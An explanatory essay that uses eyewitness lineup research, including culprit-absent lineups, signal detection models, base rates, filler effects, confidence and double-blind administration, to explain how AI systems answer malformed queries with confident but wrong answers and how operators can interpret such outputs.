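# Confident answers to malformed queries and how operators should read AI outputs

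## What a lineup tests and what makes a query malformed

A police lineup tests a witness's memory for a face. In the usual American form, an officer shows the witness six photographs. One shows the suspect, the person police think committed the crime, and the other five show fillers, people police already know to be innocent. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025) recommends fillers who fit the description the witness gave. The suspect may or may not be the culprit, the person who actually committed the crime.

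If the suspect in a six-person lineup is innocent, the culprit's face is not among the six, and the only right response is to choose nobody. Yet the six numbered faces look like six possible answers. Psychologists call this a culprit-absent (or target-absent) lineup, and they call a lineup with a guilty suspect culprit-present. The two look alike to the witness and to the police, who do not yet know whether their suspect did it.

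Mistaken choices in a lineup differ greatly in how much harm they do. In *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026) describe choosing a filler as relatively harmless, because police know at once that the choice is wrong and do not arrest the filler. Choosing an innocent suspect is dangerous, because it seems to confirm what police already believed. Fillers draw some mistaken choices away from innocent suspects and let police recognize those choices as mistakes. *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, an Association for Psychological Science report on a 2017 address by the psychologist Gary Wells, gives totals for 6,734 real lineups from eleven field studies. Witnesses chose the suspect in about 41% of them, nobody in 35% and a filler in 24%. So about 37% of the witnesses who picked someone picked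 a person police knew to be innocent. The full error rate was presumably higher, because some of the suspects must have been innocent too.

Witnesses may choose someone from a lineup even when the culprit is absent. *Eyewitness Identification Procedures* (Wells, Small and colleagues, 1998) describes an experiment with 200 witnesses to a staged crime, all of whom were told that the culprit might or might not be in the lineup. When he was in it, 54% identified him and 21% chose nobody. For the other witnesses, the experimenters removed his photograph without replacing it. If the 54% had truly recognized him, the share choosing nobody should have risen to 75%. It rose to 32%, and the remaining 68% identified an innocent person.

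Wells and his co-authors concluded that witnesses tend to pick whoever in the lineup looks most like the culprit, and someone always will, even if the culprit is absent. On this reading, the officer asks whether the culprit is there, and the witness instead answers who looks most like him. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes much the same account of language models, in which a model that answers without sufficient knowledge has answered a misreading of the user's query.

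Warning witnesses that the culprit may be absent helps. In a 1981 experiment by Roy Malpass and Patricia Devine, which Wells and colleagues also describe, 78% of witnesses to a culprit-absent lineup chose someone when the experimenters had led them to believe the culprit was there. When witnesses were warned that he might not be, 33% did. When he was present, 87% of warned witnesses still identified him. The warned group's form also had an explicit "none of the above" option, which the other group's form lacked, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the added option.

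### Four kinds of malformed query

A culprit-absent lineup is one example of a malformed query. A query is malformed when no available answer is right because the target is absent, the premise is false, the input is missing, or the system was not validated for that kind of input. An answer is right only if the information available to the system supports it, so a lucky guess does not count. The operator is the person who makes the query and acts on the output, such as a detective with a lineup or a clinician with a chatbot.

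The simplest machine equivalent of a lineup with an absent target is a multiple-choice question with no right answer among its options. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 194 questions from Arctic research papers and gave each to language models in two forms. One form offered the right answer, three wrong ones and the option "I abstain from answering". The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. The source paper contains the answer in both cases, just as someone robbed the shop even if the robber isn't among the six people in the lineup. Whether a query is malformed therefore depends on how the operator asks it, including which options they offer.

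A question can also be malformed without a list of options if it has a false premise. No year correctly answers "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?", because he won only one. Other questions lack an input and would be good ones if the operator supplied it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses competition mathematics problems from which the dataset's builders had deleted a key fact, or even the question itself.

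Input outside validated use is the loosest of the four. An answer may well be true, but nobody has measured how often such answers are. The good accuracy figures for eyewitnesses come from what Wixted and Mickes (2025) call pristine lineups. These have one suspect, at least five physically similar fillers, an administrator who does not know which is which, a warning that the culprit may be absent, and a witness whose memory nobody has tested before. Their paper, *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, puts high-confidence accuracy at around 95% for such lineups and around 80% for a highly suggestive showup, where police present the suspect alone.

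The evidence against Uriah Courtney fell far short of those conditions. At the photo lineup, the victim of a sexual assault called Courtney's picture the "most similar", said she was not sure and put her confidence at 60%. Witnesses had described a man with a goatee, but only two of the five fillers had any facial hair. The officer in charge knew which photograph was the suspect's. By the trial, the victim was certain. According to the National Academies guide, Courtney served eight years before DNA from the victim's clothing excluded him. The lineup also did not include the culprit, so the query was malformed in two ways.

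None of this applies to a merely hard query, which has a right answer that the system may not know. A witness who saw the culprit from across a wide street faces a hard query if the culprit is in the lineup and a malformed one if he is not. Better eyesight would help the witness with the hard query, but with the malformed one it could at best help him reject everyone. Outputs often don't show which kind of query the system was given. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports that a model trained to answer "I don't know" did so for unanswerable prompts and also for answerable problems beyond its ability, such as very hard mathematics. An operator cannot tell from that reply whether to find a stronger system or fix the question.

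The line between malformed and well-formed queries is not always clear. Kirichenko and colleagues also include matters of opinion and questions that nobody has yet answered, where the problem is the state of knowledge more than the query.

### The strongest match and the threshold

Signal detection theory is the study of how people and instruments tell a signal from noise. A simple model from this field shows how an honest witness can name someone from a culprit-absent lineup. Each face yields a match signal, a number for how strongly it resembles the witness's memory of the culprit. For an innocent face, the signal is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For the culprit, it is drawn from a similar distribution with a higher mean. The distance between the two means, written *d′*, measures how well the witness can tell guilty from innocent.

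The witness considers only the strongest of the six signals. If it exceeds a criterion *c*, the witness names the corresponding face, and otherwise rejects the lineup. Higher criteria determine the witness's confidence in an identification. A signal that exceeds the medium criterion but not the high one produces an identification with medium confidence.

Yang, Burke and Healy (2025), in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, spell out what the simplest version takes for granted. The signals are independent and vary equally, and the lineup is fair, so that an innocent suspect resembles the culprit no more than the fillers do. A culprit-absent lineup then amounts to six draws from the same distribution, as *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability* puts it. The chance that the witness names someone is

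P(someone named | culprit absent) = 1 − Φ(*c*)⁶

where Φ(*c*) is the chance that a single innocent face falls below the criterion. Wixted and Mickes estimated *c* at 1.27 from real lineups in Houston. An innocent face stays below 1.27 with probability 0.898, and all six do so with probability 0.898⁶, or about 0.52. The witness therefore names somebody in about 48% of culprit-absent lineups. Each of the six is equally likely to have the strongest signal, so the innocent suspect's share is a sixth of that, about 8%, and the fillers take the other 40%.

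The same fit puts the criterion for high confidence at 2.28. By the same calculation, the witness names someone with high confidence in about 7% of culprit-absent lineups, and names the innocent suspect with high confidence in about 1%. Errors are much rarer at high confidence, but some still occur even when nothing has gone wrong with the procedure.

The chance of a false match also depends on the number of faces. A single innocent face would pass the 1.27 criterion about 10% of the time. With six, the chance of a false match rises to 48%, but the risk to the suspect falls slightly because a filler sometimes has the stronger signal. This protects the suspect only when it is known which faces are fillers, so a search of a large database of unknown faces produces the extra false matches without that protection.

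Psychologists still disagree about whether witnesses compare the faces in a lineup with one another. The removal experiment seemed to prove that they do, but *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* recounts how Steven Clark and Scott Gronlund reproduced its results with a model that uses only the best match and an absolute criterion. In that model, when the culprit is removed, the next-best face often meets the criterion too.

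In the strongest-match model, a rejection means only that every signal was weak. In the rival model in *Lineup position affects guessing-based selection but not culprit-presence detection*, witnesses have a separate chance of detecting that the culprit is absent, and those who don't detect it may pick a suspect who stands out, or guess. *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model* set out to test this detection in a case where it is plausible, with all six faces sharing a conspicuous feature that the culprit lacked. In the same study, participants who expected the culprit to be present guessed more. The dispute matters for machines because a program that ranks matches and applies a threshold has no separate step for detecting absence unless someone builds one.

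### What a named suspect is worth

The 8% in the worked example is the chance that the witness names the suspect, given that the suspect is innocent. A court needs to know the chance that the suspect is guilty, given that the witness named him. Bayes' rule converts the first into the second, but it also requires the base rate *b*. For lineups, *b* is the share that contain the culprit, and for queries in general it is the share that have a right answer available.

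P(guilty | named) = P(named | guilty) × *b* ÷ [P(named | guilty) × *b* + P(named | innocent) × (1 − *b*)]

Cohen, Starns and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the proportion of guilty suspects and posterior probability of guilt*, illustrate the rule with two cautious witnesses. One has a good memory, and names a guilty suspect 46% of the time and an innocent one 3% of the time. For the witness with a weaker memory the figures are 31% and 7%. Putting those rates into the formula gives the probability that a named suspect is guilty:

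| Share of lineups that contain the culprit | Good memory | Weaker memory |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 95% |
| 50% | 94% | 82% |
| 35% | 89% | 70% |
| 20% | 79% | 53% |
| 10% | 63% | 33% |

The rows differ only in the base rate, which is how often police put the right person in front of the witnesses. To reach 95%, a level sometimes taken as "beyond reasonable doubt", the better witness needs a base rate of at least 55% and the weaker one at least 81%.

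In the odds form of the rule, the odds of guilt increase by a factor of 0.46 ÷ 0.03, or about 15, when the better witness names the suspect. If the odds were 1 to 100 beforehand, they are now about 15 to 100, so the suspect is still probably innocent.

The base rate of malformed queries also affects how operators should read confidence. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. No answer to a malformed query is right, so any confidence above zero is too high. A system can therefore look well calibrated on a test where every question has an answer and still mislead an operator whose questions sometimes have none.

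Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, found a similar result in decision models, which assign a probability to each option on a list. One model, Jev, had an average gap between confidence and accuracy of only 3 to 8 percentage points on lists with one right option. On lists with no right option, Jev and a second model, Liquid d1, answered every time, with mean confidence between 0.49 and 0.87. The probabilities must sum to one across the listed options, so the format cannot record that all of them are wrong unless "none of these" is an option.

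The remedy is abstention, which means declining to answer because the query has no supported answer, not because the request is harmful. Coverage is the share of queries a system answers when it is allowed to abstain.

### How far the comparison goes

An AI system most resembles a lineup witness when it finds the best match among candidates and then, perhaps, applies a threshold. Face searches explicitly work this way. Language models may do something similar when answering multiple-choice questions. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposed this after most of the models it tested failed to switch reliably to "none of the above" when that was the correct choice.

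Newer models show the same pattern to varying degrees. When Wilcox and colleagues replaced the right answer with a wrong one, abstention across eight current models rose by 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most. Removing the culprit from the lineup raised the witnesses' rejections by 11 points. This resemblance deserves little weight because the tasks differ and no expert in the field had checked the Arctic questions. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 74% of questions when the right answer was missing, but also on 63% when it was present, so a habit of abstaining is easy to mistake for an ability to notice that the answer is missing.

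The comparison between witnesses and language models is weakest on memory. Looking at a lineup can alter what a witness remembers, so the recommended procedure tests a witness's memory of a suspect only once. A language model carries nothing over into a fresh session, although earlier turns of the same conversation can affect its answer. Social pressure on a witness may have a counterpart in the wording of a prompt. But a model that continues a leading question may not fail in the same way as a witness who reads an officer's face, or respond to the same remedy, and only experiments on models can settle whether it does.

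Researchers can repeat a test more easily with a model than with a witness. A witness can see a lineup for the first time only once, whereas Wilcox and colleagues put every question to every model three times in each form. An operator can also repeat a query, but three matching answers from one model don't amount to agreement among three separate witnesses, and all three are wrong if the list left out the right option.

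## Police lineups in Houston and a laboratory counterpart

In 2013, robbery detectives in Houston showed photo lineups to 717 real witnesses as part of a field experiment. *Estimating the reliability of eyewitness identifications from police lineups* (Wixted, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) focuses on the 348 lineups in which the officer running the lineup did not know who the suspect was. The suspect was always a stranger to the witness, and the five fillers matched the witness's description of the robber. Witnesses saw all six photos together in 187 of these lineups (simultaneous) and one at a time in the other 161 (sequential). Witnesses who picked someone rated their choice "weak tentative", "strong tentative" or "positive", which the researchers treated as low, medium and high confidence.

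Witnesses picked the suspect 114 times, a filler 104 times and nobody 130 times. The filler picks were certainly wrong, but nobody knows how many of the 114 suspects were innocent, because guilt in a real case isn't known for certain. Wixted and Mickes therefore compared Houston with a 2025 laboratory study by Ayala, Smith and Wells. Its 6,230 participants witnessed a mock crime and then saw a lineup that the experimenters had put together with or without the culprit. The study resembled Houston's in most other respects: it had both lineup formats, fillers matched to a description, no administrator who could give the suspect away, a warning that the culprit might be absent, and an immediate confidence rating.

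### How many Houston suspects were innocent

Filler picks can be used to estimate how many of the suspects witnesses picked were guilty. In a fair lineup, an innocent suspect should be picked by mistake about as often as any one filler. Houston witnesses picked fillers with high confidence 17 times, or 3.4 times for each of the five filler places. So of the 71 suspects they picked with high confidence, only about three or four should have been innocent, which leaves roughly 95% guilty. At low confidence, witnesses picked 54 fillers and 15 suspects, and the same calculation gives only about 28% guilty. Both percentages are minimum estimates, because some of the filler picks came from lineups that did contain the culprit. They also assume the lineups were fair. If innocent suspects were picked twice as often as the average filler, the minimum at high confidence would drop to 90%.

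Estimating the base rate requires a full model, so Wixted and Mickes used the strongest-match model from the previous section. With the parameter values that best fit the Houston data, a culprit's face in a simultaneous lineup passes the witness's lowest criterion about 95% of the time, so witnesses should rarely reject a lineup that contains him. Yet they rejected 71 of the 187 simultaneous lineups. The model can explain so many rejections only if most lineups did not contain the culprit, and it fit best with 35% of suspects guilty. Fixing that share at 50% made the fit significantly worse.

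Wixted and Mickes checked the method on the laboratory data by pooling the lineups with and without the culprit, as if nobody knew which was which. The model estimated the base rate at 45% when it was actually 50%, and at 60% when it was 61%. When they removed data so that only 35% of lineups contained the culprit, the model estimated 32% for simultaneous lineups and 37% for sequential ones.

There are still reasons to treat the 65% as rough. Wixted and colleagues used the simplest model, which assumes equal variation and fair lineups, and Cohen and colleagues found that such estimates hold only when lineups are unbiased. Steblay and Wells (2020), in *Assessment of Bias in Police Lineups*, were among those who doubted that Houston's lineups were unbiased. In the original study, 49 people who had never seen the robber tried to pick the suspect from 30 of the lineups using only the written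 description. They succeeded 18% of the time, against 17% by chance. This suggests that the descriptions did not give the suspects away, but the test would not detect cases where the witness had already found the suspect's photograph on social media.

Wixted and Mickes then refitted the model to allow for innocent suspects standing out in the lineup, and the estimates did not change. They had already shown that this version could detect bias in 200,000 simulated decisions, but the Houston data had only 348, so it could well have missed a modest bias.

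The officers' records fit the estimate less well. They noted independent evidence of guilt against 85% of the suspects whom witnesses identified, and also against 52% of the suspects in lineups that witnesses rejected. Yet the fitted values imply that about 93% of the suspects in rejected lineups were innocent. Either much of that evidence was weak or the model overestimates how many suspects were innocent. As far as Wixted and Mickes know, though, the estimate is the only quantitative one for any police force, and it is well below the 50% that laboratory studies typically use.

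### The laboratory counts

The table gives the results for simultaneous lineups in the Ayala experiment, 1,390 with the culprit and 1,383 without. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

| Confidence (0–100) | Culprit present: culprit named | Culprit present: filler named | Culprit absent: "suspect" named | Culprit absent: filler named | Named suspect guilty, 50% base rate | Named suspect guilty, 35% base rate |
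|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–60) | 262 | 151 | 65 | 323 | 80% | 68% |
| Medium (70–80) | 219 | 43 | 20 | 100 | 92% | 85% |
| High (90–100) | 414 | 17 | 9 | 43 | 98% | 96% |

Another 284 witnesses rejected a lineup that contained the culprit, and 823 correctly rejected one that did not. The other 560 of the 1,383 witnesses shown a lineup without the culprit, or 40%, chose an innocent person. Only 94 of those choices, about 7% of the lineups without the culprit, count against the suspect.

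The experimenters did not designate any of the six innocent faces in those lineups as the suspect, so Wixted and Mickes assigned a sixth of the mistaken choices to an imaginary suspect and the rest to fillers. This method assumes that the lineup is perfectly fair. An innocent suspect who looked more like the culprit than the fillers did would receive a larger share of the mistaken choices.

To recompute accuracy for Houston's estimated base rate, take the rate at which witnesses named each kind of suspect and apply Bayes' rule. At low confidence they named 18.8% of guilty suspects and 4.7% of innocent ones:

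0.35 × 0.188 ÷ (0.35 × 0.188 + 0.65 × 0.047) = 0.68

At high confidence the rates are 29.8% and 0.65%, which gives an accuracy of 96%. The lower base rate reduces accuracy by 12 percentage points at low confidence but by only 2 at high confidence. Even so, it nearly doubles the share of confidently named suspects who are innocent, from about one in 47 to one in 26.

### What fillers do

If police had suspected all six people in every one of these lineups, and the witnesses had made the same choices, every mistake would have landed on a suspect. Of the 1,666 people named, 895 were the culprit, so a named suspect would have been guilty 54% of the time. With one suspect and five fillers, the figure is 90%. At low confidence, it is 33% with six suspects and 80% with one, and at high confidence it is 86% and 98%. The witnesses' choices are the same in both cases, so the whole gain comes from discarding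 the filler picks.

Police have used lineups made up entirely of suspects. In *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, Wixted and Wells (2017) compare these lineups to a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer, and describe one that helped convict Ronald Cotton of a rape he had not committed. Operators of most AI systems are in a similar position, because none of the possible outputs is marked as known to be wrong. The figures for all-suspect lineups are therefore a closer guide to reading such an output than the figures for lineups that include people known to be innocent.

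A filler pick also shows police that the witness will name someone innocent, which casts doubt on anything the same witness says about a suspect later. But fillers have a drawback. In the Ayala experiment, 15% of the witnesses whose lineup included the culprit picked a filler instead.

Psychologists disagree about whether fillers also help a witness tell a guilty suspect from an innocent one. If fillers only draw choices away from the suspect, they should reduce identifications of guilty and innocent suspects alike. In *Comparing the strength of the confidence-accuracy versus response time-accuracy relationship*, Carlson, Lockamyeir and colleagues (2025) reported experiments that allow a comparison between lineups and showups, which have no fillers. Participants who had studied a blurry picture of the culprit identified 66% of guilty suspects and 25% of innocent ones in showups, compared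 with 39% and 7% in lineups. A suspect identified from a lineup was much more likely to be guilty, but participants missed many more culprits in lineups. A stricter criterion for identifying the suspect in showups could have produced a similar tradeoff. Computed from the pooled counts, *d′*, which measures how well participants distinguished guilty suspects from innocent ones, is between 1.1 and 1.2 for both procedures.

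The opposing view is the diagnostic feature-detection hypothesis. Everyone in a well-built lineup fits the witness's description, so if the witness remembered a young man with short dark hair, all six are young men with short dark hair. Those features cannot separate the guilty from the innocent. A witness who sees the six faces together can notice what they share, disregard it, and focus on the features that differ. On this account, fillers improve the judgment itself if they match on the right features. Carlson, Jones and colleagues (2019) point out in *Lineup fairness* that fillers can in theory also resemble the suspect so closely that even a witness with a good memory struggles to pick out the culprit.

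Part of the disagreement is over which kind of discriminability to measure, the distinction in the title of *Theoretical vs. empirical discriminability*. A procedure may sort guilty suspects from innocent ones better even if the memory signals behind witnesses' choices overlap as much as before. Police care about the sorting, but only less overlap between the signals would show that fillers had helped the witness's memory.

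### All at once or one at a time

Simultaneous and sequential lineups use the same number of fillers, so comparing them can separate the two accounts. If the formats differ in discrimination, the cause must be something other than the mere presence of fillers.

Sequential lineups, which show faces one at a time, were a reform meant to stop witnesses from comparing faces and settling for the closest match. In *Judges and Wrongful Convictions*, Garrett describes how New Jersey adopted the method to prevent "comparison shopping". By 2013, up to 30% of American police agencies that used photo lineups had switched to it.

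In Houston, the model's estimates of *d′* were 2.93 for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones, a significant difference. The original 2016 analysis gave 2.87 and 2.03. When that analysis excluded 65 witnesses who had seen a photo of the suspect beforehand, had been drinking at the time of the crime, or had not been wearing their prescribed glasses, the gap narrowed to 2.74 versus 2.12 and was no longer significant, so the Houston result alone is fragile.

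The laboratory study had far more data and also found that witnesses did better with simultaneous lineups, with a *d′* of 1.96 compared with 1.69 for sequential ones. They named the culprit in 64% of simultaneous lineups that contained him and 56% of sequential ones. When he was absent, they named someone in 40% of simultaneous lineups and 42% of sequential ones, so showing the faces one at a time reduced correct identifications without reducing mistaken ones.

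Older experiments had found fewer mistaken choices with sequential lineups. Many of them stopped at the first face the witness picked, while police usually show every photograph, as both of these studies did. Kaesler, Dunn and colleagues (2020), in *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability*, reanalyzed older and newer comparisons together and found little or no advantage for simultaneous lineups in the underlying memory signals. They also found that witnesses viewing sequential lineups require stronger evidence before they choose anyone, which would explain the earlier drop in false identifications without any gain in memory. The Ayala data do not show that extra caution. They do show a modest advantage for comparing faces, which supports the feature-detection account but does not establish it.

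### Unfair lineups and blank lineups

Everything so far assumes plausible fillers. When the fillers are implausible, the suspect stands out, and witnesses who would otherwise have chosen a filler choose the suspect instead. In one of the 2025 experiments by Carlson and colleagues, participants studied the culprit's face for one second. Biased lineups raised the rate at which they named an innocent suspect from 10% to 23%, but raised the rate at which they named the guilty suspect only from 78% to 81%. In a second experiment, however, participants saw the face for five seconds and named an innocent suspect in 17% of both fair and biased lineups.

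Melissa Colloff and colleagues ran an experiment with 8,925 participants on lineups in which the suspect had a distinctive feature, such as a scar or a tattoo. When the experimenters did nothing to stop the feature from making the suspect stand out, participants identified him more readily and were also worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. Their accuracy fell at every level of confidence, so police cannot tell from a witness's confidence that a lineup was unfair.

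Wixted and Wells describe a "dud effect", in which fillers who look nothing like the culprit make witnesses more confident when they pick an innocent person who resembles him. Fillers who fit the verbal description may also be inadequate if police found the suspect in some other way. Michael McAlister spent 29 years in prison for a sexual assault after police picked him out because he resembled a composite sketch made with the victim's help. Wixted and Wells argue that in such a case the fillers also need to resemble the sketch.

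Police can test a witness with a blank lineup before showing the actual one. A blank lineup consists entirely of fillers, so it is a deliberately malformed query, and police know that the only right response is to choose no one. In *Psychology of Lineup Identifications*, Wells (1984) staged the theft of a video game in front of 192 students, who believed it was real. Half went straight to a lineup that included a suspect. The other half saw a blank lineup before the actual one, with a warning that the suspect might not be there. Students who rejected the blank lineup were less likely to make a false identification in the actual lineup than those who chose someone from the blank one. They also did better than the students who had never seen a blank lineup.

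The early choosers might do worse because they have weaker memories, or because their first choice affects their second. *The information gained from witnesses responses to an initial blank* (2012) reports evidence of both. In its first two studies, with a total of 303 participants, people who had picked someone from the blank lineup were more likely to reject the next one, as if committed to their first answer. In another study, 200 participants had to choose a face, and the early choosers had poorer memories of the culprit on average. Among people who rejected the blank lineup, those who did so confidently later made more reliable suspect identifications.

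The blank lineup works as a screen, but picking an innocent face from it may lead a witness to pass over the real culprit afterward. This makes the procedure less attractive when there is only one witness.

### Confidence at the first test

By the time Wixted and Wells wrote, courts had grown skeptical of confident witnesses. New Jersey instructed jurors that confidence was generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy, and Georgia's supreme court had advised trial judges not to tell jurors that they could consider a witness's confidence. Wixted and Wells objected that these rules did not distinguish confidence at the first lineup from confidence at trial, which is very different.

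They claim that low confidence at the first test is always a warning, no matter how good the witness's view was or how careful the police were. They also claim that high confidence at that test indicates high accuracy, but only for adults and only if police ran a pristine lineup of the kind described earlier and took a confidence statement immediately. Confidence expressed later is a poor guide, partly because encouragement from police inflates it.

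The Marshall Project's *Eyewitness testimony is unreliable or is it* (2015) reported that Wells and Wixted agreed that juries should consider only a witness's initial confidence, and only if it was recorded and the lineup was fair.

Some of the older pessimism came from the way researchers measured accuracy. Until the mid-2010s, most researchers comparing confidence with accuracy counted every filler pick as an error. Newer analyses leave out filler picks and measure how often an identified suspect is guilty. In the Ayala table, this change alone raises accuracy at high confidence from 86% to 98%. The higher figure is the relevant one for a jury, since police do not prosecute fillers. An AI system that has no fillers should be compared with the 86% figure, which measures how often confident witnesses are right.

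### What a poor view does to confidence

A distant or hurried view weakens memory, but researchers dispute whether witnesses realize this. According to the likelihood ratio theory that Wixted and Mickes favor, witnesses who know they had a poor view require a stronger match before they claim to be certain. Highly confident identifications should then become rare but not much less accurate.

The Ayala experiment simulated viewing distances from 10 to 210 feet. At 10 feet, 33% of participants identified a suspect with high confidence. At 210 feet, fewer than 3% did, but those identifications were still correct 89% of the time. As distance grew and memories weakened, participants set a higher criterion for high confidence, as the theory predicts, even though they set a lower one for picking anyone at all.

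This accuracy did not hold in every study. In a 2020 experiment by Lockamyeir and colleagues that Wixted and Mickes reanalyzed, 1,194 participants saw the culprit from a simulated 20 meters and could barely tell guilty from innocent. By the usual count, 19 of them identified a suspect with high confidence, and only 63% of those identifications were right. Wixted and Mickes reply that with numbers this small, a few careless participants could have lowered the figure. But roughly 40 people confidently picked someone from a lineup without the culprit, and the usual count divides that number by six to get about seven errors. With that many people choosing wrongly, the low accuracy is hard to attribute to a few careless participants.

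Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi divided the Houston robberies into those where the witness had a good view and those where the view was poor. The share of high-confidence choices that fell on the suspect dropped from 87% with a good view to 71% with a poor one. Wixted and Mickes found almost the same drop in the Ayala data, where they could also check who was guilty. A confidently identified suspect was guilty 98% of the time with the better views and 96% with the poorer ones. A poor view therefore made witnesses less reliable, but most of their additional errors were identifications of fillers rather than innocent suspects.

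Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025), in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*, went furthest in making conditions lifelike. They used virtual-reality headsets to show 1,055 people, including 842 children aged 5 to 13, two men stealing a woman's shopping bags in a park. The thieves' faces were visible for either 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then saw one lineup with a culprit and one without. Memory was poor throughout, with *d′* between 0.14 and 0.66, and the longer view made no significant difference.

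When children identified a suspect at the highest level of confidence, they were right about 56% of the time. The 9- to 13-year-olds did better than the younger ones, at about 70%, but that figure is based on six correct identifications. The 213 adults made only eight identifications at the top level, all of an innocent person, which were too few to calculate an accuracy rate for suspects.

These results weaken the idea that confidence is informative for everyone under good procedure. They weaken Wixted and Wells's claim less, because it excluded children. The adults behaved partly as the likelihood ratio theory predicts. They used the top of the scale for about 3% or 4% of their decisions, while the youngest children used it for about a third. But eight confident errors out of eight hardly support the theory's other half, and the researchers had to stop collecting data early because confident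 identifications were so scarce.

Moore and colleagues also list adult studies in which high-confidence accuracy fell below 95%, the level they took Wixted and Wells to mean by "remarkably accurate". The circumstances include a ten-minute delay before the lineup, witnesses over 30, slow decisions and poor face recognition ability. None of these is unusual, and a court will seldom know how good a particular witness is at recognizing faces.

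### What the DNA exonerations can show

Laboratory evidence does not establish how often real witnesses are confident but wrong at the first lineup. Both sides have looked for an answer in the cases of people whom DNA tests later cleared. Brandon Garrett, a law professor, studied the first 250 such exonerations in the United States. Witnesses had misidentified 190 of these people, and Garrett obtained trial records for 161. Nearly all the witnesses were certain at trial.

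Accounts differ on how certain the witnesses were at first. Wixted and Wells, citing Garrett, say that most of these exonerees were first identified with low confidence. BuzzFeed News' *Study Of Houston Robberies Finds That Eyewitnesses Are Surprisingly Reliable* reported that in 92 cases, or 57%, testimony clearly showed that the witness had not been certain at the first identification. Garrett describes the same 92 cases more broadly, as ones in which witnesses either had not been certain earlier or had identified other people.

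Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence*, break the number down, with a total of 91 instead of 92:

- In 64 cases the witness had earlier picked a filler, picked another suspect, or picked nobody.
- In 34 cases the witness testified to having been unsure at first.
- In 15 cases the witness said they had never seen the culprit's face.

Some cases fall into more than one group. Only 34 of the 161, or 21%, fit the description "unsure at first". The loose version has a respectable source, though. In a passage quoted by The American Prospect, Garrett first says that witnesses in 57% of the trials had earlier been uncertain, then mentions the ones who had picked someone else or no one.

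Even the 34 rest on what witnesses remembered at trial about their earlier confidence. Police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases. Wixted and Mickes observe that confident errors at the first test are hard to find among the exonerations, but the missing records are as good an explanation for this as the reliability of witnesses. Garrett also found signs that police had contaminated the identification in 125 of the trials, so few of these cases could test a claim about well-run lineups.

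Berkowitz and colleagues complain more broadly that some psychologists have told courts and journals that "confidence trumps all". They quote Wixted's testimony in a 2019 New York trial that confidence on the initial test was the most important factor. They add that memory may be contaminated before the first lineup, for instance if the witness has seen the suspect's picture in a newspaper. They found that eyewitness memory had first led police to the suspect in 321 of 703 exonerations involving mistaken witnesses.

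Wixted and Mickes reject the slogan as a misreading. They say that each case must be judged individually, and that the speed of a witness's decision and the words the witness uses are also informative. They accept that a confident identification may be worthless if the witness's memory was contaminated beforehand, and that their conditions do not hold in most real cases. When Wixted and Wells wrote that confidence could override every other consideration, they were referring to low confidence.

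The two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both treat an unsure first identification as a danger sign and confidence at trial as nearly worthless. They differ on how much weight a confident first identification deserves when no one can be sure the conditions were met. The evidence supports giving it considerable weight when police documented a fair, double-blind lineup and the witness is an adult who had a reasonable view, and much less when any of that is missing.

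### Testing a witness once

The 64 witnesses who first picked someone else or nobody are better evidence for a different rule, that police should test a witness's memory of a suspect only once. Wixted and Wells proposed it in a 2021 paper with Garrett and Elizabeth Loftus, both of whom had signed the Berkowitz critique.

After a witness has studied a suspect's photograph, the face will look familiar the next time, and the witness may not know whether they remember it from the crime or from the photograph. If the suspect is also the only person in both lineups, the second one singles him out even if each lineup was fair on its own.

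In the Cotton case, the victim studied the photo lineup for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." Police later showed her a live lineup that included Cotton. The actual rapist was in neither lineup, but by the trial she was sure it was Cotton. Years later, she recalled being completely confident from the beginning.

McKinley Cromedy's case shows the risk of ignoring a witness's first response, which is the informative one under the test-once rule. A rape victim in New Jersey looked through thousands of police photographs, including Cromedy's, and did not identify him. Almost eight months later she saw him crossing a street, thought she recognized him and called the police, who showed her only Cromedy, through one-way glass. At trial she was "absolutely sure" of her identification. DNA tests later excluded him.

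The rule does not prevent police from showing a blank lineup first, since a blank lineup has no suspect in it.

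## Lineup administrators and prompts that reveal the expected answer

The officers who ran the Houston lineups did not know which of the six people was the suspect. In this procedure, called double-blind administration, neither the witness nor the administrator knows which answer the police expect. Medical researchers take the same precaution in drug trials, where neither the doctor nor the patient knows who is taking the placebo. Wells and colleagues recommended double-blind lineups in 1998. Nearly twenty years later, many American jurisdictions still had not adopted them, according to a 2017 article by the psychologists Margaret Bull Kovera and Andrew Evelo, excerpted in Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures*.

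An officer who knows which person in a lineup is the suspect can influence the witness's choice, the witness's confidence in it and the written record of both. Operators who include a suspicion in a prompt may influence a language model's answer in some of the same ways.

### Steering the choice

An officer can reveal the suspect through very small cues, without intending to. Kovera and Evelo imagine an officer who says "take your time" when a witness lingers on the suspect, but reminds the witness to look at all the photos when they linger on a filler. If a witness hesitates between numbers two and three, the officer might ask what looks familiar about number two, the suspect.

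According to Kovera and Evelo, such cues mainly affect witnesses who would otherwise have picked a filler. This undermines the protection that fillers provide, because a choice that would have been a sign of guessing instead counts as an identification of the suspect.

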